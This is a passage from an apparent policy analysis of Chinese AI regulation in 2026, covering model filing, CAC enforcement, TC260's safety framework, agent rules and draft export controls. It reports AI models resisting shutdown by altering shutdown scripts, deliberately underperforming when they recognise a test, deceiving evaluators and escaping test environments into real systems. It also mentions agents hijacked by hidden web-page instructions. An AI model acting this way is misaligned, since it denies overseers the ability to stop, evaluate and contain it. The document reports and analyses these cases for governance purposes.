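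Research is also exempt from filing, though it has to pass the ethics committees that became mandatory in 2026. According to Legal 500, certain projects, including highly autonomous AI for safety-critical settings, may also need a review by outside experts. A model with dangerous abilities but no planned use in such a setting might not need that outside review. Much depends on how committees assess risk, and CAICT and another standards institute were still planning the supporting standards in the spring. University and company committees review their own colleagues' work unless they hand the review to an outside centre.

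Open weights are harder to classify because the standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interface, which does not clearly cover a company that only uploads weights. Most leading Chinese developers also run public chatbots, so the CAC could influence an upload by threatening action against the developer's chatbot. But it would have to act before the upload, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and promised the weights for later that month, ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* debated whether Beijing had any mechanism to catch a dangerous model before such a release.

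A company that serves only foreign users doesn't have to file either. Since 16 October 2026, however, it may have to register the export of certain AI technologies with the Ministry of Commerce (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026). DeepSeek and MiniMax have done so for open releases and overseas licensing, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. Registration gives officials a record of what leaves the country but doesn't test whether it is dangerous.

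### What regulators enforce

The CAC enforces its AI rules largely through campaigns, in which its offices across the country pursue one kind of violation for a few months. In June 2025 it reported that, in the first phase of a campaign against the misuse of AI, officials had acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed more than 960,000 pieces of illegal content. These figures show that the CAC can mobilise many people and platforms quickly, but they are a poor measure of how well it could examine a frontier model, because a platform can delete thousands of posts with one search.

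Three months later the Cyberspace Administration of China published ten model cases from its enforcement of the rules on cybersecurity, personal data and AI. One concerned the duty to assess the safety of synthetic media, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases* (2025). Regulators publish such cases to show other companies what they will punish, so this one is evidence that they treat a missing assessment as a violation in itself.

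In February 2026, only five months after the labelling rules took effect, the CAC was already enforcing them against ordinary accounts that posted false AI-generated information without a label. Missing labels are easy to find and prove, which makes them a good target for a campaign.

The next one, in April 2026, aimed more directly at AI companies. Legal 500 lists its targets as unfiled services, weak content review, poor control of training data, missing labels, and false or harmful output. In June the CAC added a platform where the public can report violations. Complaints will mostly concern harms that users can see, such as a fake video or an abusive chatbot.

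Sheehan says that the campaign also led to an order for MiniMax, a developer in Shanghai, to add safeguards against generating malicious code. The filing tests do not require such safeguards. The CAC apparently used a campaign about applications to demand protection against cyberattacks, without waiting for TC260 to change the standard. This is only one case, and the safeguard limits what users can obtain from the service rather than what the model can do. But it is the clearest evidence so far that the CAC will use its existing powers against something other than bad content.

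The rules on human-like interaction had a more visible effect. Shortly before they came into force in July 2026, the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* that the two companies, among China's largest technology firms, would switch those agents off. The CAC had not yet punished anyone under the new rules. The companies had known the final text since April and apparently found it easier to drop the feature than to make it comply.

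Companies may be less obedient when a rule affects their main business. Custom characters are a sideline for ByteDance and Alibaba, whereas a frontier model can determine whether a company keeps its customers and investors. The Apple case suggests that even then a company will wait for its filing if it has no other way to reach Chinese users. A developer of open-weight models has more options because it can win users abroad while it waits to launch its service in China.

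### Could filing stop a dangerous model?

Anthropic's Mythos prompted this debate. Chen Yixin called the American model a possible threat to Chinese infrastructure because it is good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Observers expect a Chinese model of similar ability soon. An article in the trade publication Compliance Week, *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026), gives the optimistic view in its title.

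Sheehan says officials in Washington spent months working out which agency should deal with such models, while Chinese companies already know where to send their test results and the CAC already has staff who receive them. He expects the CAC to "bolt" cyber tests onto the filing procedure first. If a Chinese developer suddenly reached the level of Mythos, he would expect a staged release. Ministries and operators of critical infrastructure would get the model first so that they could repair their systems, followed by selected companies and eventually the public, perhaps with open weights. Kevin Xu, who writes the technology newsletter Interconnected, also expects a delay while banks and public utilities fix their software, since defenders can use the same model as attackers to find weaknesses.

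Both men are describing what officials would probably do, but the written rules would not require a company to cooperate. Jordan Schneider, the host, asked them what would happen if a developer under pressure from competitors released a much stronger model. Sheehan thought this unlikely but acknowledged that the required tests do not cover cyber capabilities. A company could complete its filing honestly and still release a model that nobody in government had checked for hacking ability. A separate ChinaTalk article, *China's Mythos Moment*, presents this as one of three plausible futures. In that scenario, a model is released openly and security professionals discover what it can do a few days later.

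The objection to relying on the CAC is that its expertise and incentives both centre on content. According to Sheehan, companies spend the overwhelming majority of their testing time on political and social topics. If a chatbot insults the Party, screenshots spread within hours and someone at the CAC has to explain how it passed review. The CAC also has a reason not to delay a frontier model, because if the feared danger never materialised it would have to answer to the NDRC, MIIT and a company that China is counting on.

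Lack of skill is the easier problem to solve, because the CAC can borrow expertise. The organisations that helped it draft the chatbot standard included China's national computer emergency response centre, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, Fudan University, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The individual drafters include a Yang Min, very probably the Fudan scientist whose team built the simulated workplace for testing agents. So some of the people who could design a test for loss of control have already helped to write that standard.

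The CAC will have more reason to test for some dangers than for others. It is China's cybersecurity regulator as well as its censor, and a wave of AI-assisted hacking would be its failure, so it has good reason to add cyber tests. It has less reason to take on biological weapons, which would require specialists from other parts of the state. Loss of control falls somewhere between. Wang Lihong's remarks in September suggest that the CAC's cybersecurity officials take it seriously, but to test for it they would need more access than an API gives them, before the company was ready to launch.

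Regulators could add new test items fairly quickly. Companies could use TC260's technical document as soon as it was published in February 2024, whereas the national standard based on it took another 14 months to issue and six more to take effect. If the CAC wanted a cyber test urgently, it could use another technical document and refuse filings that did not follow it, which would make the test binding on public chatbots.

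But additional tests would apply only to services that already have to file. The CAC would have to widen the scope of the 2023 measures or write a new rule to cover models that a company uses in-house, publishes only as weights or sells only abroad. It would also have to base the filing requirement on what a model can do, instead of on influence over public opinion as it does now. The growth and research ministries that co-signed the 2023 measures would presumably have to agree to these changes.

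## Guidance and technical standards on loss of control and misuse

Chinese standards bodies have written about loss of control since 2024, in far more detail than the filing rules do. So far, the documents that discuss it carry no penalties. The longest is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 updates every September during the government's cybersecurity week.

TC260 works under the CAC's guidance, so the framework is a fair record of which dangers the agency will acknowledge publicly. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on the second version, suggested that the CAC was in no hurry to issue new binding law and was using these updates to maintain its influence. If so, the guidance is a substitute for binding rules, but it could also become a first draft of them, as TC260's early guidance on labels and chatbot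 safety did.

### Three versions in two years

| Subject | Version 1.0 (Sept 2024) | Version 2.0 (Sept 2025) | Version 3.0 (Sept 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future AI might gather resources, copy itself and seek power | The same danger, after a sudden "leap" in intelligence | Adds misbehaviour that testers have already reported |
| AI agents | No separate heading | No separate heading | A heading of their own and a long appendix |
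| Advice to developers | General | Over 30 measures for developers, operators and users, stage by stage | Adds risk levels and detailed controls on agents |
| Main drafters under TC260 | Contributors from across the field | The national computer emergency response centre | The CAC's data and technology centre and a cyberspace research academy |

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* described version 1.0 as China's first framework of this kind and said it covered frontier risks substantially. Geopolitechs compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual. Version 2.0 calls for kill switches, a way to roll a model back to an earlier release, and checks on third-party tools before deployment. According to Outlook India, it also introduced the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

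TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) now reports cases of loss of control as well as predicting it. It says a model may break rules to finish a task, take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A text box describes cases from industry reports in which some models kept working after an order to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script, and others deliberately did worse once they recognised a test. In the most serious cases, models trying to raise their scores got out of the test environment and broke into real systems. This matches the July attack on Hugging Face, although the box names no company.

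TC260 classifies this behaviour as an "inherent" risk, meaning a flaw in the model itself. It keeps the larger danger, that AI escapes human control altogether, under risks to society, which the English edition calls "secondary". Xi used the Chinese terms for both categories in his July speech. The classification is useful in practice because officials can check before release whether a model stops when ordered to, but they cannot test for a future struggle between humans and machines.

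Within two months of Xi's speech, Version 3.0 repeated part of it almost word for word. Under the principle on loss of control, TC260 calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for AI that always stays under human control. It repeats Xi's request for laws but adds no requirements for companies. TC260 also promises to "actively study" shared guidelines for catastrophic risks, which suggests that this work is at an early stage. In the same chapter, it calls AI innovation the "first priority" and asks regulators to leave room for error.

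### Misuse, open weights and everything else

Among misuse risks, cyberattacks get the most attention. Version 3.0 covers them under a separate heading, with passages on human attackers who need only describe what they want in plain language, defences that cannot keep up, and agents that start an attack by themselves while pursuing a legitimate task. The last is as much a loss-of-control risk as a misuse risk.

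Biological weapons have received less attention. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 warn that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and version 1.0 says developers should keep sensitive data on them out of training. The preface to version 3.0 highlights cyberattacks, harm that spreads from networks into the physical world, and AI that speeds up its own improvement, but does not mention biology. AI Safety in China reports that China's arms control white paper of late 2025 flags the combination of AI with dual-use chemicals (those with civilian and military uses), but no other way AI could contribute to weapons of mass destruction.

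Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern in version 2.0 about the abuse of open-source models. In version 3.0, TC260 explains the problem more exactly, saying that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and the developer cannot repair every copy. TC260 also criticises closed models in the same passage, saying their safety rules are opaque, hard for outsiders to audit and impossible for users to adjust. A regulator could cite the passage to justify either restricting or encouraging open release.

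The framework covers much more than severe risk. OhmyNews's *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026), a South Korean commentary, lists ideological security, cognitive warfare, information cocoons, cultural diversity and carbon targets among the framework's subjects. TC260 also counts other countries' export controls as an inherent risk of AI, because they can cut off chips and software. Because the list is so long, a ministry can claim to be implementing the framework while working only on the parts it prefers.

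杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reproduces a state television interview that Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, gave soon after the release. He said that the framework is not mandatory, but that regulators can use it as a ruler to measure companies, and that users will trust companies that follow it. The regulatory incentive is stronger, since a company under investigation would much rather show that it had met the CAC's own standard. But this incentive only works when a regulator already has a legal reason to investigate.

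Version 3.0 would grade risk by where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. OhmyNews reports that there are five levels, with detailed rules to follow for each industry. The grading could matter a great deal if a ministry adopted it, because a duty that depended on intelligence could apply even to models that are never released to the public, which filing does not cover.

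### From OpenClaw to a policy on agents

Guidance has moved fastest towards law on AI agents. Chinese authorities issued security warnings about OpenClaw in March 2026. On 10 April, an industry alliance published a guide for companies that use such agents, covering them from installation to removal and including a self-inspection checklist, according to GMT8 Press' *"OpenClaw Class Intelligent Agent Deployment Risk Management Guide" officially released* (2026).

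On 8 May the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued a policy for all AI agents, the Implementation Opinions on the Standardised Application and Innovative Development of Agents. It identifies "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers are to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They should protect agents against poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and software vulnerabilities. Users should know which decisions an agent has taken by itself and keep the final say.

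*从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* (Mondaq, 2026), the first half of a guide for companies by Chinese lawyers, describes the Opinions as a policy document that shows where regulation is heading. Outlook India less carefully calls them "rules" that "require" action. The government normally uses "implementation opinions" to tell officials and industry what it wants, and they rank below a departmental rule. A company would not break the law merely by failing to improve its ability to block an agent.

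The company could still be liable if the agent did damage. The lawyers give the example of a customer service agent that should only look up orders but has such wide permissions that it starts issuing refunds. Another agent, while fixing a program, might run a command that deletes a database. A court or regulator could find that the company had neglected its duties under existing cybersecurity, data or consumer protection laws by not setting proper limits on permissions. The Opinions would then help define what a careful company does.

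Most of the lawyers' cases involve a bad configuration or an outsider who hijacks the agent, for instance with instructions hidden in a web page. "Loss of control" therefore covers a wider and more ordinary set of failures here than in Xi's speech. But the two sets of failures overlap. In the second half of the Mondaq guide, the lawyers advise companies to test whether an agent will get round its limits to complete a badly specified task, which is very close to what AI safety researchers worry about. They also say that a company should fix the problems its tests reveal before a high-risk agent goes live.

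TC260's more detailed advice is in an appendix to version 3.0. According to OhmyNews, companies should give each agent its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs, have a person approve high-risk operations, and withdraw the agent's credentials when they retire it. The commentary compares this to personnel management and mentions an existing national document on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026. GB/Z marks a guiding technical document, which has even less force than a recommended standard.

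These controls should work fairly well against mistakes and hijacking, but they depend on the agent staying inside the system that issues its permissions. TC260 itself lists models obtaining permissions without authorisation as a risk, and a model that can break out of a sandbox may also find a way around an approval step. Developers of such models would need to test whether the controls hold against an agent that is trying to evade them.

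### The mandatory standard for agents

By September 2026, China had begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. The Standard reports that Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world. If the drafters finish it, it will probably be the first Chinese text to make part of the guidance on loss of control mandatory.

The Standardization Law allows mandatory standards only for a few purposes, including the safety of people and property and national security. A ministry or regulator proposes the project, and the Standardization Administration takes public comments for at least 30 days on whether the standard is needed. Experts then write the text, in this field usually through TC260. The public normally has at least 60 days to comment on the draft, and China notifies the World Trade Organization if the standard could affect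 trade. After a technical review, the State Council or a body it authorises approves the standard, and companies get a transition period before it takes effect.

Standards usually take one to two years, so one begun in mid-2026 would appear between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The last part of the process can be quick, as it was for the mandatory standard on labelling AI content, which went from public draft to final text in less than six months. A published draft will therefore be a much better sign of timing than another official promise.

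Once a mandatory standard is in force, nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that fails it. The penalties come from other laws, such as the Product Quality Law. Mandatory standards suit agents that companies sell, which laboratories can test like any other product. They are much less suited to a developer's internal experiments, and would probably not cover an evaluation like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They are also hard to enforce on free software such as OpenClaw, which came from abroad. Regulators could order Chinese cloud companies to stop hosting a version that fails the standard, but they could not recall the copies on people's computers.

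The drafters will most likely start from the measures in the May policy and the TC260 appendix, such as identities, limited permissions, logs, human approval and a working way to stop the agent. Companies know how to build these, and the NDRC and MIIT have already endorsed the general idea. A requirement to show that a model can't escape from a sealed environment would do more to reduce severe risk, but it would be harder to write into a standard. Testers don't yet agree on how long to try or what counts as a pass, and a model that recognises the test may behave well until it is over.

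### Plans for an emergency

Xi has asked for early warning and emergency response since April 2025, and this part of his request has produced plans and a technical guide but very little law aimed at AI. The national emergency plan, which the Central Committee and the State Council revised in February 2025, covers AI safety alongside earthquakes, epidemics and cyberattacks. It directs officials to prepare but does not require developers to report when a model misbehaves.

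On 22 September 2025, TC260 issued practice guidelines for companies on how to classify AI security incidents, grade their severity and respond to them. AI Safety in China notes that the guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks. They are for generative AI services, but the Mondaq guide recommends them for agents as well, since an agent can cause unusual emergencies, such as repeating a failed task until it overloads a company's systems. This is sensible advice, but it also shows that within a year the guidelines were no longer adequate for agents.

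The closest binding duty is in a general cybersecurity rule. Since November 2025 the CAC has required companies that run networks to report serious incidents, normally within four hours, or within one hour if they operate critical infrastructure. If a Chinese model broke into a power company, the power company would have to report it, but it is less clear that the developer would have to if its own systems were still working normally. An escape that did no damage would probably not count as a serious incident, although regulators could learn the most from that kind. The NDRC's promise in November to have developers disclose incidents would fill this gap if it became a rule.

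The amendment of the Emergency Response Law in the same month is weaker evidence than it looks. The Standing Committee changed 15 laws in one decision, a method lawmakers tend to use for small adjustments. The law defines emergencies as natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and threats to public order, so officials could use its powers after a severe AI accident even if the law doesn't mention AI. A duty to prepare for such an accident would have to address AI specifically, because a company needs to know in advance what to monitor and whom to call.

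Emergency plans also rely on somebody being able to stop the system. A developer can cut off access to a closed model within minutes, but cannot switch off other people's copies of an open-weight model.

### What the testing programmes measure

Monitoring and early warning need good tests, and Chinese officials admit they lack some of them. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in September that China urgently needs regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's safeguards (央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). In the same report, a researcher from the academy that worked on version 3.0 said that under the intended system, companies would assess themselves, outside bodies would verify the results, and regulators would make spot checks.

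*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an MIIT research centre began recruiting companies and experts to help build its own safety benchmark. The centre said that existing frameworks did not meet complex safety needs and that industry needed a standardised platform. The benchmark is to combine human oversight with stress tests and fuzzing, in which software feeds a model many odd or malformed inputs to find failures. It will measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness.

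The benchmark's design covers 31 risks in five categories. This is very probably the same list as in the filing standard for chatbots, which also has 31 risks in five categories and has no item for a model's ability to hack, help build a weapon or escape. "Value alignment" could in principle include a model that disobeys its developer, but in Chinese standards the term often refers to the values in a model's answers. The benchmark could improve how testers attack a model's safeguards without giving regulators any new information about severe risk. In July the centre was still looking for partners, so there were no results to judge.

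CAICT, the think tank under MIIT, has gone further on misuse. In late 2025 it tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against people seeking help with cyberattacks. Like the filing tests, this test measures refusals rather than how much damage a model could do. But it found a weakness that the filing tests do not cover, and CAICT has close links to two regulators.

### Why CAICT ranked loss of control low

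CAICT's medium-to-low ranking of loss of control, from the same period, is hard to reconcile with Xi's words unless the term has more than one meaning. CAICT ranked the risk that a future system with general intelligence would escape, which it thought unlikely in the near term. The May policy deals with agents that companies already use, and an official can consistently consider the risk from future systems remote and the risk from current agents urgent.

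The incidents of summer 2026 make that division harder to defend. The systems that escaped were not generally intelligent in CAICT's sense, but they did some of the things that people had expected only from generally intelligent ones. In version 3.0, TC260 treats refusing shutdown and breaking into outside systems as present flaws, and warns in the preface that AI may develop in ways people can't predict or control. If CAICT repeated its ranking today, it would have to decide how to classify these cases.

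CAICT's order of priorities is defensible because Chinese regulators have few people who can examine a frontier model, and poorly secured agents are already leaking data. Work on permissions and logs also helps against some kinds of runaway behaviour. But it would be risky for officials to decide what can wait by likelihood alone, because a containment test takes years to develop and is of no use after the accident. CAICT's own January report, *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026), says that AI safety is becoming harder to test and that traditional management does not fit it well.

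Judging by the ranking, MIIT's advisers think loss of control is unlikely, so the ministry will probably resist expensive duties to prevent it. MIIT would help negotiate any joint rule. The CAC's cybersecurity officials sound more worried. Both positions could change, but the disagreement helps explain why guidance has come so much faster than rules.

### When guidance becomes compulsory

The table grades the main texts by what they can do to a company.

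| Text | Date | What it covers | Legal force for companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory agent standard | In drafting | Safety of AI agents | None yet; a ban on failing products once in force |
| Implementation Opinions on agents | May 2026 | "Operational loss of control" | Policy; may influence how regulators and courts apply existing laws |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Sept 2026 | Loss of control, cyberattack, agents and much else | Voluntary; a yardstick for regulators |
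| Agent identity document (GB/Z) | 2026 | Identity of agents | Voluntary |
| TC260 incident guidelines | Sept 2025 | Security incidents in generative AI services | Voluntary |
| OpenClaw guide | Apr 2026 | Companies' use of similar agents | Voluntary; from an industry alliance |
| National emergency plan | Feb 2025 | Emergencies of all kinds | None; it directs officials |

Of four well-known pieces of TC260 guidance on AI that are old enough to judge, two have become formal standards. In February 2025, a mandatory standard replaced its August 2023 guide to labelling generated content. In the same year, its February 2024 safety requirements for chatbots became the recommended standard used for filing. The advice on loss of control in the first two versions of the framework is still voluntary, and so are the incident guidelines. Two out of four is a high rate, but the sample is tiny and favours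 documents that became well known because they were turned into standards. TC260 has issued dozens of practice guides on cybersecurity in general, and most have remained advice.

The two that hardened each explained how to meet a duty that a ministry rule already imposed. Companies had to label synthetic content and assess a chatbot's safety before anyone had told them exactly how, so both regulators and companies wanted the detail. No rule yet requires developers to keep a model contained, so there is no existing duty for the framework's advice on containment to explain. The framework's first two versions also changed too much from one year to the next to serve as a test that companies could pass or fail.

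Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reported that plans for technical standards already included frontier risks in early 2025, so standards bodies have had time to prepare. The agent standard could be binding without a ministry rule, because a mandatory standard creates a legal duty by itself. The labelling guide took 18 months to become compulsory. For the loss-of-control principle of September 2025 to match that pace, it would have to be in a final mandatory standard by about March 2027, which would require a public draft almost immediately.

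## The proposed export restrictions and what developers have done

While standards bodies draft rules for agents, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) has proposed binding export controls on the most capable models. On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a plan to add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The catalogue rests on existing trade law, so the ministries can finalise the additions without waiting for the legislature. The additions could cover a model because of its size or world ranking, even if it has no users in China.

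### From private talks to a draft

In June 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) held private talks with developers about limiting foreign access to their best models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, a summary written in July, names Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.AI) among the companies involved. Officials had decided nothing at that point, and the options ranged from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

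Legal scholars had already suggested a similar range of restrictions. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers in May at a roundtable held by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court. Under the proposal, developers would file basic open-source technology with a regulator. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed.

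Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of a biological or chemical weapon, or find weaknesses in computer systems. This is closer to a safety rule than Chen's tiers are, because it is based on specific harms. But most strong coding models can find some software weaknesses, so regulators would need a threshold to avoid banning nearly every frontier release.

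By late July, a commentary account run by China Central Television was explaining graded control to ordinary viewers. According to Cheung and Wang, officials at the meetings with companies had suggested using the National Security Law against anyone who leaks or steals AI technology. That idea is meant to protect secrets and would do nothing about a model that breaks out of a test.

The draft export restrictions came about four months after the talks began. The State Council has had an AI law on its agenda since 2023 but has not published a draft. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) could move faster because it already had a legal instrument and needed only one other ministry to sign.

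### What the draft would control

The full draft covers 40 technologies, of which 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would ban exports of 14 of them and require a licence for the other 26.

The prohibited AI items include the core technology of large models trained on the state's most sensitive data and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, national defence or core government work. Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson report that the ban would also cover AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The restricted items include other important large models, voiceprint recognition and the design of advanced AI and memory chips.

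For a frontier model, the licence requirement would cover the weights and much that developers normally keep private. ChinaTalk lists important checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), source code, architecture design, and methods for making training and use more efficient.

ChinaTalk gives three thresholds, any one of which is enough:

- at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic calculations of a computer, used in training
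- at least 2 trillion parameters
- "global leading capability", meaning a place in the world's top ten

The first figure also appears in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and in a Californian law. No Chinese model is known to have reached it by late October, and the largest had used only about a fifth as much computation. The second threshold matters more for now, because Chinese developers are short of computing power and often build models that use only a small part of their network for each answer, which makes them large for the computation they need. A developer could stay under this threshold by building a slightly smaller model, but that would be hard for one that plans, as Alibaba does, to build models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

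The top-ten test is the vaguest. It can be based on overall performance, ability at a specialised task, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency, and the draft does not specify a ranking. Rankings often differ, so a company might need a licence for a model that ranks tenth on one leaderboard and thirtieth on another.

The restriction may also depend on a model's training data. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes it as covering models that were trained on "important data" and also meet the size or ranking test. The CAC defines such data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. If the data condition applies to every large model, a developer that trained only on ordinary public text could argue that it needs no licence; otherwise, size alone would be enough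 to require one. The final catalogue will have to clarify this, since it could determine whether the rule covers most of China's leading models or only a few.

The public could comment until 15 November, and Ding and Anderson still described the plan as a draft two days later. The previous revision of the catalogue took about six months from draft to final text, and the one before took about a year. At a similar pace, the AI items would become final between roughly May and October 2027. Companies may get no transition period, because the ministries' notice of July 2025 put the previous revision into force on the day they published it. If the new restrictions take effect, anyone who exports a restricted technology without a licence could face fines or prosecution under existing trade law.

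The registration requirement is already binding. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of any of the 40 technologies in advance, including deals already under way. It applies when a Chinese company sells a technology abroad, licenses it to foreigners or comes under foreign control, and MOFCOM can add other situations. ChinaTalk found no precedent for the requirement in earlier revisions and thinks Beijing wants better data before deciding what to license.

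The clause on foreign control probably reflects the case of Manus, an AI agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but the deal was reversed after an NDRC-led security review. Under the new catalogue, MOFCOM could stop a similar sale by refusing a licence, wherever the company had moved its headquarters.

### Kimi K3 and a closed model

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters, so it meets the size threshold. It probably meets the ranking test too, since it came first on a leaderboard for front-end coding when Moonshot released it in July. The restriction would not apply to Kimi K3 if training on "important data" is a condition for every model and Moonshot used none.

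Even if the restriction applies, Kimi K3's weights would be exempt, because Moonshot uploaded them on 27 July and the draft excludes technology that is already public. Foreign users could therefore keep downloading the model. But Moonshot would need a licence to give a foreign partner its unpublished training code and data pipelines.

A larger successor would be a harder case. Its weights would be secret until Moonshot uploaded them, so the upload itself might count as an export. MOFCOM has promised automatic licences for such cases. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, companies engaged in open-source AI development could go ahead once they had registered. Moonshot would probably only have to register before publishing the weights.

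Applicants must state on the current form who will receive the technology and what they will use it for, which they can't usefully answer for a model that anyone can download. The form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which officials may intend to use to catch open releases. Published accounts of the procedure mention no requirement that developers show they have tested the model for dangerous abilities.

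Even so, registration would give officials advance notice of a release, which the current filing rules do not guarantee when a developer only uploads weights. MOFCOM could use that time to call the company. It could also stop granting the licences automatically, much as the CAC delayed chatbots for months in the first year of filing.

For a closed model that meets the thresholds, the result depends mainly on where the developer puts the copy.

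| What the developer does | Does it count as an export? | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model online | No | No licence |
| Runs it on its own servers abroad | Yes | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| Puts it on a foreign company's cloud servers | Yes | Probably a full licence |
| Licenses or sells the weights to a foreign company | Yes | Full licence |

These rules would affect Chinese companies differently. Z.AI already offers models through American cloud services such as Amazon's, and might need a full licence to offer a closed frontier model that way. The rules would barely affect a company that serves foreign customers from data centres in China.

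### Safety, know-how or bargaining power

MOFCOM presents the draft as a safety measure. Its spokesperson warned that AI able to write and modify malicious code by itself could be used against critical infrastructure, defence companies and core government systems, and could endanger all of humanity if it fell into the wrong hands. The spokesperson also promised to keep AI "under human control", in much the same words as Xi's July speech.

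The cyber items support this explanation. A government that fears AI-assisted hacking has good reason to keep AI hacking tools away from criminals, and doing so would protect Chinese critical infrastructure as much as any other country's. The exemption for online access can also be defended on safety grounds, because the developer of a closed model can monitor how customers use it and cut them off.

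The rest of the draft fits the aim of protecting know-how much better than that of containing dangerous technology. A model can fall under the controls by ranking among the ten safest in the world, which makes little sense if the ministries are trying to contain danger but is reasonable if they want to keep valuable technology. The controls apply only when technology crosses the border or comes under foreign control, so a developer could use a hazardous model in-house, or sell it to any Chinese customer, without a licence. The same catalogue would also restrict methods for making solar cells, a technology that poses no risk of escaping human control.

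Chinese experts quoted by Global Times gave both economic and security reasons. Cui Fan of the University of International Business and Economics spoke of protecting the country's economic and technological interests and stopping foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced technology. Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher at an industry website, said listing AI would prevent proliferation and harm to international peace.

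ChinaTalk sorts the AI items into those that mainly protect intellectual property, such as frontier models and chip designs, and those that mainly protect the state, such as training data, cyber capabilities and technology for China's minority languages. It adds that Xi does not separate the two, since he said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on national security. So a MOFCOM official could sincerely describe the whole list as a matter of *anquan*, a word that covers both security in this sense and preventing accidents.

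Bargaining power explains the proposed restrictions on models less well than it explains China's earlier export controls. In recent years Beijing has used the catalogue mostly for fields in which other countries depend on China, such as the processing of rare earths and battery materials. Foreign companies that lose access to a Chinese model can switch to an American one or keep using the open weights they already have. The draft could still be useful in talks with Washington, which has its own controls on chips. Ryan Etzcorn of Ankura China Advisors, a consultancy, interprets the draft as a signal that steadier relations with the West will not stop Beijing from acting.

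The draft is best described as a trade control that also guards against hacking. It would do almost nothing about loss of control, because it doesn't require developers to test a model, keep it contained or report an escape. But it shows that Chinese ministries are willing to base legal duties on a model's size and ability, which they had avoided in the rules on chatbots. A later safety rule could use the same thresholds.

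### Why Beijing keeps the weights open

The draft promises automatic licences for open-source work, which suggests that misuse is not officials' main worry. If it were, they would be strictest about open weights, because nobody can recall them after release. TC260 had warned in September that users can remove an open model's safeguards, so the ministries presumably knew the danger and thought the benefits were greater.

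Cheung and Wang attribute those benefits largely to China's shortage of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much as America. When a company publishes a model, developers around the world improve it for free and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to it. Open weights also let a ministry, bank or army unit run a model offline and train it on secret data, without depending on a supplier that could cut off access.

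Releasing models openly also helps China abroad. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and Singapore built a national model on Alibaba's Qwen. Zhang Huibin, a legal scholar, argues that countries adopting Chinese models will also come to accept Chinese technical standards. An export ban on the best models would undermine these gains and make Xi's promises in Shanghai look insincere.

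A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights changes little for national security. The engineer argued that few people have enough computing power to run the largest models on a threatening scale, and that the United States, which does, already has better models. This is a fair point about a model as large as Kimi K3, but it is weaker for a criminal group that can rent servers for a few days. According to Ding and Anderson, the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

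The engineer's argument will also get weaker as computing becomes cheaper and smaller models match the abilities of today's large ones. Chen's proposal would have dealt with this by requiring a security assessment before a frontier release. The ministries took up his export controls but left out the assessment for open releases.

### What companies have promised

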